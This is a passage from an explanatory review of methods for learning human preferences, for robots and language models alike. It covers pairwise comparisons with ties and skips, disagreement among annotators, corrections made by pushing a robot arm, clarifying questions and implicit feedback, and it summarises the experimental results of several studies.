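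The short-sighted teacher imitates someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. For the skipping and tying teachers, the threshold is 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length, so it rises as the policy improves.

The researchers tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, running each combination ten times. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, and often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On the four-legged walking task, the skipping and tying teachers were more useful than the perfect one. The researchers don't single out the short-sighted teacher as a problem when they discuss the results.

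The reward model assumes that people answer much as the random teacher does, so a wrong theory of the person can't be the main reason for the poor results with that teacher. The main reason is probably that each answer carries less information. The mistaken teacher doesn't fit the assumption, because it is as likely to err on obvious pairs as on close ones. To reduce the damage, Lee and colleagues softened every label, counting a chosen clip as 95% preferred instead of 100%, but this helped only marginally. The experiments used two algorithms, one from 2021 and the other an updated version of the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. They also changed only one kind of behaviour at a time, whereas a real user may be forgetful, careless and inconsistent in the same session.

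### When people want different things

Pooling answers from several people can hide a disagreement. Suppose 60 users firmly prefer the detour and 40 firmly prefer the direct run. A program that pools their answers estimates a 60% chance of preferring the detour, which under Bradley–Terry means the detour is better by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. One hundred users who all slightly preferred the detour would produce the same estimate. A robot trained on this estimate takes the detour every time, which is fine for users with a slight preference but always wrong for the 40 who firmly prefer the direct run.

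The program can distinguish the two groups if it records who gave each answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to learn a few rewards, each shared by a group of similar users. The program assigns each user to the reward that best explains their answers, refits each reward mostly to the users assigned to it, and repeats. Users outside a group still have a small weight in its reward, which keeps a small group's reward from overfitting.

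Researchers tested learning one reward per group of users, using 30 simulated users who gave different weights to three aspects of a robot's movement, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing pairs. With three or five groups, the resulting policies served users better, both on average and among the worst-off 30%, than a single pooled reward or a separate reward for each user. The pooled reward was learned from contradictory labels, and each separate reward from too few. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Real users' preferences may not fit three known features, and a designer still has to choose the number of groups.

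The same problem arises with language models, where many annotators usually contribute to one reward model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that annotators can disagree about a pair of replies because of ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or different values, and that a majority vote can under-represent some social groups. It cites a study by Ali and colleagues in which the trained model's behavior depended on who the annotators were and how their disagreements were handled.

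It is hard to tell from the answers alone which of these causes is at work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how annotators read a prompt and two replies. Annotators who re-read parts of the text tended to agree with one another, while longer reading paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a reply was not associated with more disagreement, so skimming doesn't seem to be the main cause in that dataset. These are only associations, though, and a difficult pair could cause both the looping and the disagreement.

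Contradictory answers can also make a reward model learn the wrong thing. In initial experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data for language models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial features such as text format. This is plausible, because if half the annotators want brevity and half want detail, length no longer predicts their answers, and any accidental pattern left in the data predicts them better. The researchers could avoid some of these conflicts by first writing down what each preference was about.

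When several people have judged the same pair, the program can at least keep the proportion who preferred each reply. If six out of ten prefer one reply, a majority vote records only that it won, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. With a *soft label* of 0.6, training stops pushing them apart once the difference reaches 0.41. The soft label preserves the split but, as with the coffee runs, doesn't show whether the annotators were divided or unsure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore trains reward models that predict a spread as well as an average score for each reply, and compares them with models trained on soft labels and on majority votes.

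### Letting people skip or call a tie

The simplest remedy for a close pair is to let the person call it a tie. A tie moves the estimated rewards of the two options closer together, while a skip tells the program nothing about the reward, even though the two answers may feel alike to the person.

Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows how much evidence a tie provides. If δ is the first clip's reward minus the second's, the probabilities of the three answers are proportional to exp(δ/2) for the first clip, exp(−δ/2) for the second and a constant ν for a tie. With ν = 1, a tie has a 33% chance when the clips are equal and a 12% chance when they differ by 4 points. One tie therefore nearly triples the odds that the clips are equal rather than 4 points apart.

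This may explain why the teacher that declares ties in *B-Pref* beat the perfect one on the four-legged robot. The perfect teacher picks a winner even when the two clips barely differ, and its answer looks the same as it would for an obvious pair. The reward model then keeps increasing the difference between two scores that should be similar.

Skipping also uses the person's time, since they have already watched the clips, and it leaves few answers if many pairs are close. In the experiments for *CLARIFY*, a later method for avoiding close pairs, the researchers used better recordings than usual for three tasks so that a teacher that often skipped would not make every method fail.

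### Learning which pairs people can tell apart

If people skip certain pairs, a program can learn to stop asking about similar ones. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. A neural network turns each clip into 16 numbers, and the person's answers determine which clips should have similar numbers.

Two rules shape the map. The first moves two clips closer together if the person couldn't choose between them and farther apart if the person could. On its own, this rule can put all the indistinguishable clips at a single point, and it doesn't use the information about which clip won. The second rule takes two clearly answered pairs and arranges the four clips so that the winners are close together, the losers are close together, and the winners are far from the losers. Because it combines every clearly answered pair with every other,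 the number of training examples grows with the square of the number of such answers, which helps when there are few of them.

The program starts with a random batch of questions. It then estimates the distances on the map at which people usually gave clear answers, draws more pairs with those distances, and asks about the pairs on which its reward models differ most.

Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher that skips a pair if the difference in reward is less than half of what an average clip earns. On a task where a robot arm turns a dial, the teacher could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions, compared with 32% of those that another method chose purely by disagreement. CLARIFY's policies succeeded 77.5% of the time and the other method's 57.3%. Training on the true reward gave 76.5%, so CLARIFY had little left to gain on this task. On a hammering task, however, CLARIFY reached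 only 27%, while training on the true reward reached 72%.

The researchers also answered questions themselves for a walking robot, 100 per run in three runs with each method. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY's questions and 67% of the time for questions picked by disagreement. By the bound above, each answer gave at most 0.44 bits with CLARIFY and at most 0.09 bits with disagreement. The policies trained on CLARIFY's questions earned more reward, 421 against 266, but both were well short of the roughly 800 that CLARIFY had reached with 200 simulated answers.

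The map works best when people skip because the clips look alike. A user who skips the two toast videos does so because hygiene and care conflict, but the program treats the skip as if the videos were identical and moves them closer together. It will then ask fewer questions about the conflict it needs to learn about.

### A separate answer for conflicts

A small change to one option can reveal whether a person is indifferent or torn. Suppose a user can't choose between the direct run and the detour, and the program then offers a direct run with slightly less tilt. Someone who found the two equal should now pick the improved run. Someone torn between the laptop and the person probably still can't choose. A program that records a tie in both cases will misread the torn user.

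Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a fourth answer, "incomparable", and replace the single reward with one for each objective. For a car with two objectives, speed and safety, let a and b be the first drive's advantage in each, which may be negative. Each answer receives a score:

- first is better: (a + b)/2
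- second is better: −(a + b)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|a − b|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters α and β set how readily the person uses the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives these probabilities.

| First drive's advantage in speed and safety | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
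|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |

A single reward that added speed and safety would give a difference of zero in both of the last two rows, so it couldn't distinguish them.

Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Training is most reliable when the loss is shaped like a bowl, because small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. But "incomparable" must be likely both when the first drive is much faster and less safe and when it is much slower and safer, and unlikely halfway between, where the drives are equal. Its loss is therefore low at both ends and higher in the middle. Drago and colleagues prove that every model meeting their basic requirements has this problem when there are two or more objectives. Training may stop at a solution that isn't the best, and their bound on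 the resulting error grows with the share of "incomparable" answers.

More objectives also make it harder to work out what each one is. The answers always determine the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two diverge. Even so, any policy that is best for some weighting of the two learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. The designer also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

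The case for this method is so far mathematical, with a small grid world as an illustration. The method also assumes that "incomparable" always indicates a conflict. If a user pressed that button because the video was blurry, the program would wrongly infer a conflict.

### Asking what mattered

A program can ask about the objectives instead of inferring them from a pattern of answers. In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan added questions about features to ordinary comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), users say which option is better and which features of an option are preferable. "Pragmatic" refers to how people infer more from a remark than it literally states. If a user explains a choice by mentioning the laptop but not the tilt of the cup, the tilt probably mattered less.

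A reason can make an uninformative comparison useful. Suppose run A stays further than run B from both the laptop and the person, and the program doesn't know which of the two the user mainly cares about. The user will probably choose A either way, so the choice doesn't show which one matters more. If the program then asks which distance mattered and the user names the right one 80% of the time, the reason alone provides 0.28 bits. Reasons can also help keep a reward model from relying on spurious cues. But people who misidentify what was wrong with a run, as some participants in Merker and colleagues' coffee study did, will mislead the program.

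*Comparative language feedback* lets users say in their own words how a run could be better. After watching one, a user might say "stay further from the laptop". To use this comment, a program has to connect phrases with differences between trajectories. According to Torne and colleagues, a 2025 method by Hirota and colleagues first learns a shared space for language and trajectories, then uses the comments to refine a single reward. In such a space, "further from the laptop" can correspond to a direction, and the program can infer from the comment that reward increases that way. A choice between two clips shows only which one the user prefers overall. However, learning the space takes data, and a comment doesn't specify how much to change, so "further from the laptop" might mean two centimetres or twenty.

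### Freeform preferences

Torne and colleagues keep the aspects separate throughout. An annotator watches two complete runs, names aspects such as speed, hygiene or plating quality, and says which run is better in each. A vision-language model learns to score a run on any aspect described in words. The policy then trains on recorded runs labelled with their scores on each aspect. When the robot is in use, the designer asks for high scores and the policy imitates the kind of run that would earn them.

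They compared this with asking for one overall preference, testing each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. The two methods received roughly the same number of labels, so the overall-preference method used many more pairs of videos.

| Task | Freeform preferences | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% |
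| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 34% |

The bowl task exaggerates the benefit for our purposes. It tests whether the designer can tell a trained policy which bowl to use, and a policy trained on one overall score cannot take that instruction. Without this task, the averages still differ widely, at 73% and 39%. For the shorts, collecting as many overall preferences as labels on separate aspects would have cost too much. The researchers collected about 1,300 overall preferences and about 2,400 aspect labels, and the overall preferences still took longer to collect.

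The advantage was much smaller in a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes in the right order. The success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the uncertainty of three runs. How the program used the scores mattered more in this task. Success fell to 18% when the program averaged the same kind of multi-aspect scores and used them to weight the recorded runs, instead of training a policy to aim for particular scores.

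Annotators produced each label about 1.85 times faster because they gave several labels per viewing. An annotator who gives five labels per pair would still spend roughly 2.7 times as long on each pair as one who gives a single label. The researchers fixed the aspects in advance for three of the four real tasks and let annotators invent their own only for the toast task. In that task, annotators gave 41 different descriptions across 295 pairs, which the researchers reduced to five aspects for the policy.

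Freeform answers help the program discover what matters, but not how much weight to give each aspect. An annotator can say that the detour is better for the laptop and worse for the person without saying how much worse for the person is acceptable. In the coffee task, the program could have measured those differences anyway. A policy that aims for high scores on every aspect doesn't need the weights as long as some run does well on all of them. When no such run exists, somebody still has to choose which aspects to favor.

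### Whether to drop the hard questions

Several of these methods avoid pairs that people find hard to compare. One objection is that people hesitate most where their intent is least clear, so a program that asks only easy questions may never learn what they want in those cases.

Two studies provide evidence for this objection. Lee and colleagues gave the tying teacher 2,000 questions about the four-legged robot and compared ways of choosing them. Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than the other rules, but also better policies. In *CLARIFY*, a version that asked only about the pairs it expected to be clearest succeeded 61% of the time on the dial task, against 77.5% for the standard version, and 49% against 68% on a sweeping task. The researchers think the clearest pairs were too similar to one another.

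In *S-EPOA*, by contrast, policies improved when the program avoided close pairs. One difference is that the simulated teacher in *S-EPOA* guessed on such pairs, which adds errors to the data, while the one in *B-Pref* accurately called them ties. Hard questions are therefore less risky when the person can call a tie instead of guessing.

The reason a pair is hard also matters, as the coffee task shows. Suppose the user penalizes tilt and closeness to the laptop by one point per unit each, and the program has to estimate the penalty w for closeness to the person. Compared with the direct run, the detour gains 5 points for the laptop but loses 1 for tilt and 3w for the person, so its advantage is 4 − 3w points. The user finds the two runs equal when w is about 1.33. If the program has to distinguish w = 1.2 from w = 1.5, the chances that the user chooses the detour are 60% and 38% respectively,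 and the answer provides about 0.04 bits of information about w.

Doubling every difference makes the two runs easier to tell apart but keeps the conflict between them. The chances become 69% and 27%, and the answer provides 0.13 bits, more than three times as much. Shrinking the differences would bring the information towards zero. A pair in which one run is better in every respect would also provide almost no information, since the user would make the same choice with either value of w.

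The pairs worth dropping are those whose clips look alike. Pairs with large, opposing differences may be just as hard to answer, but a program learns from them how much one feature is worth relative to another. A rule based only on the difference in total reward can't tell these two kinds of pair apart, because that difference is close to zero in both. The simulated teacher in *CLARIFY* uses such a rule, so it would skip both kinds.

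A tie on the conflicting pair would be especially useful, because the program could infer directly from it that 4 − 3w is close to zero. This calculation assumes that people weigh large opposing differences as steadily as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the toast example suggests that they often can't. A designer can check whether the tie is real by offering a slightly improved version of one run. If the user now chooses the improved run, the tie was real and the program can use it to set the weight. If the user still can't decide, the program should record a conflict and ask what would settle it.

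## Learning from corrections and clarifying questions

A comparison limits the user to the runs the program has picked. If both pass too close to the laptop, neither answer shows where the user wants the cup to go, but a push on the arm does. A push is harder to interpret because it requires a guess about what else the user could have done, whereas a comparison shows exactly which run the user turned down.

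### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues use one formula for all kinds of feedback. Let C be the set of things the person could have done, and let ψ(c) be the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The probability that the person chooses c is

P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. Feedback that fits this formula is a *reward-rational choice*. With two clips and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the options for six kinds of signal.

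| Signal | What the person could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked either clip | The run in that clip |
| Demonstration | Shown any path | That path |
| Push | Moved the arm by any amount | The planned path, bent through the new position |
| Instruction | Used any other relevant sentence | Any run that fits the sentence |
| Praise or punishment | Given the other one | For praise, the run just seen; for punishment, the run the person expected |
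| State of a room | Left it in any other state | The past behaviour that would produce this state |

The other sentences a person could have used matter even when the one they chose seems clear. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A program can infer that the person did not want this only if it considers what else they might have said.

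A program can become unjustifiably confident if it is wrong about which corrections the user could have made. Suppose a user pushes the arm 5 cm further from the laptop. They want either 5 or 20 cm of extra clearance, with equal probability, and lose one point for every 5 cm by which the result differs from what they want. The program assumes they could have pushed the arm by 0, 5 or 20 cm. With β = 1, the probability of a 5 cm push is 0.71 if the user wanted 5 cm and 0.05 if they wanted 20 cm. The program therefore becomes 94% confident that the user wanted 5 cm.

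But suppose a shelf made it impossible to push the arm more than 5 cm, leaving only 0 and 5 cm as options. Either user would then choose 5 cm with probability 0.73, so the push gives no information about which clearance the user wanted. The program's confidence comes entirely from assuming an option the user didn't have. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

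### From a push to a new weight

Robots that work near people usually give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path when the person lets go, so a user who dislikes the path has to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat the push as evidence about the reward, so the robot can change the rest of its path. As in the coffee task, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot learns in four steps.

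1. It plans the best path under its current estimate of the weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes, it works out the path they probably wanted by bending the planned one. The start and end stay fixed, the point of contact moves in the direction of the push, and neighbouring points move with it. Moving only the point of contact would put a sudden spike in the path.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and adjusts the weights by the difference: new θ = old θ + α(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)). Φ is the list of feature totals and α sets the size of the step.
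4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

The third step follows from assuming that the bent path earns more true reward than the planned one, and that people avoid pushing harder than they need to. The exact calculation would be too slow to run while someone is holding the arm, so the robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full probability distribution over them, and plans as if nobody will push it again.

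Changing the weights affects more than the part of the path the person touched. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a person pushes a robot away from one obstacle, and the new plan also keeps the robot further from a second obstacle that it hasn't reached yet. A method that only bends the path would not make this second change.

In simulation, Losey and colleagues found that their method did better than bending the path or giving way, and almost as well as a much slower solution computed offline. They also ran two studies in which people corrected a real seven-jointed arm that had started with the wrong objective. Participants taught it during the task and preferred it to a robot that didn't learn.

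### Weights the person didn't mean to change

It is difficult to push a robot arm in a way that changes only one thing. Suppose the weights for closeness to the laptop and for tilt are both −1, and the planned path has totals of 6 for closeness and 1 for tilt. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop and tips the cup slightly in the process, so the bent path has totals of 2 and 3. With α = 0.1, the update gives

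- closeness to the laptop: −1 + 0.1 × (2 − 6) = −1.4
- tilt: −1 + 0.1 × (3 − 1) = −0.8

The user wanted the first change, but the second lowers the penalty for tilt, so the robot now does less to avoid spilling the coffee. After five pushes like this, the penalty would be zero.

Losey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each push is meant to change one feature. For each feature, the robot works out how the totals would shift if only that feature's weight changed, then picks the feature whose predicted shift best matches the push. If each weight affects only its own feature, and all do so equally, the robot picks the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 4 and tilt by 2, so the robot moves the closeness weight to −1.4 and leaves the tilt weight at −1. The user can still correct the tilt with another push.

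The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had tipped the cup by 5 units, the robot would have updated only the weight for tilt, and in the wrong direction. The rule also slows learning when the user wants to change two things at once.

Several pushes may also form a single correction. For example, a user might move the arm away from the laptop and then straighten the cup. A robot that replans after the first push will briefly act as if the cup's tilt mattered less. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot learn from a series of pushes together rather than from each one separately.

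A third remedy is to estimate how far to trust a correction. Wang and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 method by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues that estimates whether the robot's current model can explain a correction. If it can't, the model may lack a feature the person cares about, as in the earlier cup and laptop example. In the formula above, low confidence corresponds to a low β. If β were 0.1 instead of 1 in the shelf example, the push would have raised the program's confidence from 50% to only 55%. A robot that estimated its confidence well would do less damage when it guessed the options wrong, but it would also learn less from good corrections.

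### How people correct and when they step in

Before pushing the robot, a user decides at every moment whether to let it continue, but most methods ignore these decisions. Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether these choices contain useful information, using existing recordings of 120 people supervising a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They analysed the 876 corrections made in the first 90% of the planned movement.

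They turned each correction into pairwise preferences in two ways. To capture *how* the person corrected the robot, they treated the corrected path as better than the rest of the path it replaced, comparing the paths either as a whole or at 30 matching points. To capture *when* the person stepped in, they assumed the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse, so each moment before the correction was better than the next. They also tried a version in which the behaviour first improved and then got worse. They trained a small neural network on these preferences to score the robot's behaviour.

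Nobody can observe a participant's true scores, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In *goal inference*, the program had to work out where on a 40 by 60 cm surface the robot was meant to go. In *correction forecasting*, it had to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

| Preferences used | Error in goal inference | Error in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| How, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
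| How, whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| When, getting steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| When, improving and then getting worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The goal inference error measures how far the program's probabilities were from a narrow bell curve around the true goal, with zero being a perfect match. These figures come from the tests the researchers used to choose their settings, and the final comparison gave similar results. The way people corrected the robot was most useful for inferring the goal, while the timing of their corrections was most useful for predicting the next one. A program that learned one score from each did well on both tests, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single reading on either test. It did about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen.

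The timing result supports the idea that people step in after a decline. When the researchers shuffled the order of the scores, forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six models they compared. But people don't always step in when a robot is failing, or hold back when it is succeeding, so timing may partly measure how patient or nervous they are. The study also didn't have a robot act on the learned scores, so it doesn't show that reading the timing would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

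### Asking for another demonstration

Users can correct only the problems they notice. In the coffee study described earlier, people who watched the robot's run often failed to identify the feature it had learned badly. Merker and colleagues had the robot name that feature and ask for new demonstrations. The request followed a template, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

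The robot then weights the old and new demonstrations differently. It assumes that the first set is reliable for every feature except the neglected one, and that the new set is reliable mainly for the feature the robot named. Pooling them would be a mistake, because a person who concentrates on the laptop may become careless about the tilt of the cup.

In simulation, a teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more. The reward generally improved faster when the robot asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones. There was less to gain when the neglected feature was the arm's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other features often kept the arm at a good height anyway.

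The twelve real participants each gave three new demonstrations per task under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, the true reward of its chosen runs rose by 0.021, on a scale where the best and worst test runs differ by 1. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. So more demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse unless the robot had named the feature they were about.

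Most of the gain seems to come from that knowledge. When the researchers gave the demonstrations from the explanation condition equal weight for every feature, the reward fell by 0.017. When they used the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But a robot can justify those weights only if it has told the person what to concentrate on. The explanation was always correct in this study, but a robot that named the wrong feature would discount good evidence about that feature.

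### Putting a preference into words

A language model can also infer unstated preferences from demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tests this with instructions such as "prepare an apple", which don't specify whether to wash or cut the apple or where to put it. The system sees a few unlabeled demonstrations by the same person and must infer which of 290 preferences applies to a new instruction.

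In *Inferring the Unspoken*, the strongest models made almost no errors on some kinds of task when they received the preference in words. They did much worse when they had to infer it, so planning wasn't the main obstacle. Having the model write down the inferred preference before acting recovered much of the lost performance. Written preferences also carried over to unfamiliar rooms, while models that imitated the demonstrations directly depended on the rooms they had seen. The data were synthetic, the scenes were simulated, and the researchers gave the system relevant demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that a real assistant would first have to find these in its memory.

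### Edits and rules

When a user rewrites part of an assistant's draft, the edit is a correction, like a push on a robot arm. The program can treat the edited text as better than the draft without assuming it is perfect. Edits are also ambiguous in the same ways as pushes. Someone who shortens a letter may cut a polite closing line by accident, and a program could conclude that they dislike politeness. The user may also leave a clumsy sentence alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort, so unedited text is only weak evidence of approval.

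CIPHER (Gao et al., 2024) infers preferences from the user's edits to a system's output. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CIPHER with their own method, CLIPR, which learns written rules through conversation. They also tested GATE, which asks open-ended questions and then consults the transcript each time it makes a decision.

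CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the possible responses to each, but not the user's choices. A language model looks for differences between the responses that might matter to the user, such as hot or cold drinks. The user answers questions about these differences one at a time, and the model turns the answers into a short numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". CLIPR then uses the rules to make decisions.

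The program also monitors its accuracy. If accuracy falls well below its previous average, the program may ask another question and propose a new rule. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last change.

| Test | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, kitchen requests | 83.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Simulated users, tidying a house | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4% |
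| Simulated users, fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| 30 people, familiar kinds of request | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 30 people, new kinds of request | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

A language model simulated the users by answering from a fixed list of preferences, and the CIPHER figures in those rows are for the better of two versions. With real people, CLIPR was significantly more accurate than both alternatives on familiar requests, but on new ones it significantly beat only CIPHER. These tests also provide little evidence about how people normally edit, because each decision was a choice from a short list and an "edit" replaced one option with another.

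The check on new rules gave some protection against bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted its own preferences, CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 changes that followed. But if a user's preferences changed, for example because they went on a diet, the check could reject a correct new rule because it conflicted with earlier decisions.

CLIPR made up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, but that figure doesn't measure the user's time. To monitor its accuracy, CLIPR needs the user to accept each decision or name a better one. The simulated experiments took these judgements from an answer key. If a user stopped giving them, CLIPR would still have its original rules but could no longer detect when they were failing.

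### Questions for a user who may stop answering

A user may lose patience before answering every question, so the program should ask the most valuable ones first. The value of a question is the expected quality of the best result with the answer, minus the expected quality of the best result without it. For a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of would normally have little value, but it could be the best question if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

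In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to ask such questions about images. They split each very detailed description of a photograph into separate details, hid 1 to 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The model then wrote a final description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

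The researchers trained one version with a patient simulated user and another with a user who could stop answering at any point. This table shows the share of hidden details each version recovered when it could ask one question per hidden detail.

| Assistant | No questions | Patient simulated user | Impatient simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
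| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Before training, the assistant recovered 14.8% of the details without asking questions and 27.7% with a patient user. The improvement from training therefore came almost entirely from better questions, not better guessing. Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even when the assistant later worked with impatient users. The assistants were also poor at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they made that decision themselves, the share of details that the trained versions recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

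The researchers then tested the patient-trained version on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions improved the images more. They raised the similarity between the generated image and the photograph by 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant, on a scale where identical images score 1.

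The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words. Rounds still took less time, at 440 seconds compared with 534. Pranav M R and colleagues caution that none of these figures measures mental effort.

Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer. A person who wants a picture for a birthday card may not have decided what colour the balloons should be. Good questions might help them decide, but might also lead them to invent a preference on the spot.

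### The cost of each signal to the user

The studies measured the burden on users in different ways, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Participants in the May 2026 study by Merker and colleagues needed about 15 to 17 seconds per demonstration. Naming the neglected feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, which averaged 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation and about 28 without it, and they still had to move the same arm along the same route. Five of the twelve participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred neither.

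Conversation avoids the physical work. After answering at most five questions to set up CLIPR, participants said it took less effort and was less frustrating than the alternatives, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately. However, Hyk and Saisubramanian recruited only people aged 18 to 30, and the ratings cover a single session, so they can't show whether people would keep judging the program's decisions for months.

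Since the formula for reward-rational choice applies to every kind of feedback, a program can also calculate how much it expects to learn from each kind and subtract the effort required of the user. Jeon and colleagues compared kinds of feedback without counting effort. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. If effort is counted, a tired user might reasonably want the comparisons earlier.

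### What people do when they aren't teaching

Some signals take no extra effort from the user, because they come from what the user is already doing. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas while a robot assisted. Participants could press buttons to rate the robot, but the program also learned from the steps they chose to take next. It assumed that the same weights explain both what people do and what they want from the robot. In simulation, combining the two sources improved the program's estimate of the person's preferences, and tests with real people showed a similar trend.

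The program in the pizza task can list the steps available to the person at each moment, so it can reasonably infer what they turned down. It is harder to tell what a user of a language assistant has turned down. A user who copies a reply probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it, or may have read it, been satisfied and moved on.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a copy as the result of two things: the user likes the reply, and the situation is one in which they would act on that. Let p be the probability of the first and t the probability of the second. The user copies the reply with probability pt, and if they don't, the probability that they liked it anyway is

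p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose users like 70% of replies and copy only replies they like. For factual questions, where people often paste the answer into a document, they might copy 90% of the replies they like, so an uncopied reply has a 19% chance of being one the user liked. In casual conversation, they might copy only 10% of the replies they like, which raises that chance to 68%. A program that counts every uncopied reply as a failure would wrongly learn that users dislike casual conversation.

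The ImplicitRM method trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. It uses both to divide the uncopied replies among three possibilities: liked but not copied, disliked by a user who would have copied a good reply, and disliked by a user who wouldn't have copied anything. It then retrains both models on these estimates and repeats the process. On three datasets, the learned reward explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in users' true preferences. Counting every uncopied reply as disliked gave 12%, 15% and 55%, and the best of the other methods reached 28%, 48% and 75%.

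Wang and colleagues started with datasets of explicit ratings and simulated which of the liked replies people would copy, so these experiments include no copying by real users. They also assumed that nobody copies a reply they dislike, although people do copy bad answers, for example to complain about them.

The researchers prove that their training objective is correct on average if the program's estimates for the groups are right, but data on copying alone can't show whether those estimates are right. A reply would be copied equally often if 70% of users liked it and 10% of those copied it, or if 10% liked it and 70% of those copied it. The program observes only the product of p and t, just as a robot learning from demonstrations observes only the product of attention and weight. To separate the two, it has to rely on assumptions about how each varies between replies. Asking a small sample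 of users whether they liked a reply would provide direct evidence about p, but would interrupt them.

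## Having a language model rewrite the reward after each choice

Most of the methods described so far adjust the weights of a fixed list of features, so they can't account for a feature missing from the list, such as the coffee arm's speed. A language model that writes the reward as code can add a penalty for speed if the simulator's code exposes the arm's velocity. It can also write a reasonable first draft of the reward from its general knowledge of cups, laptops and people, which leaves less for the user to teach.

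### From judging behaviour to writing code

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 as the reward. Before training, the user wrote a prompt with a few examples of the behaviour they wanted. After each attempt, a program described the outcome in words and GPT-3 judged whether it met the user's objective. The learner received a reward of 1 if it did and 0 if it did not.

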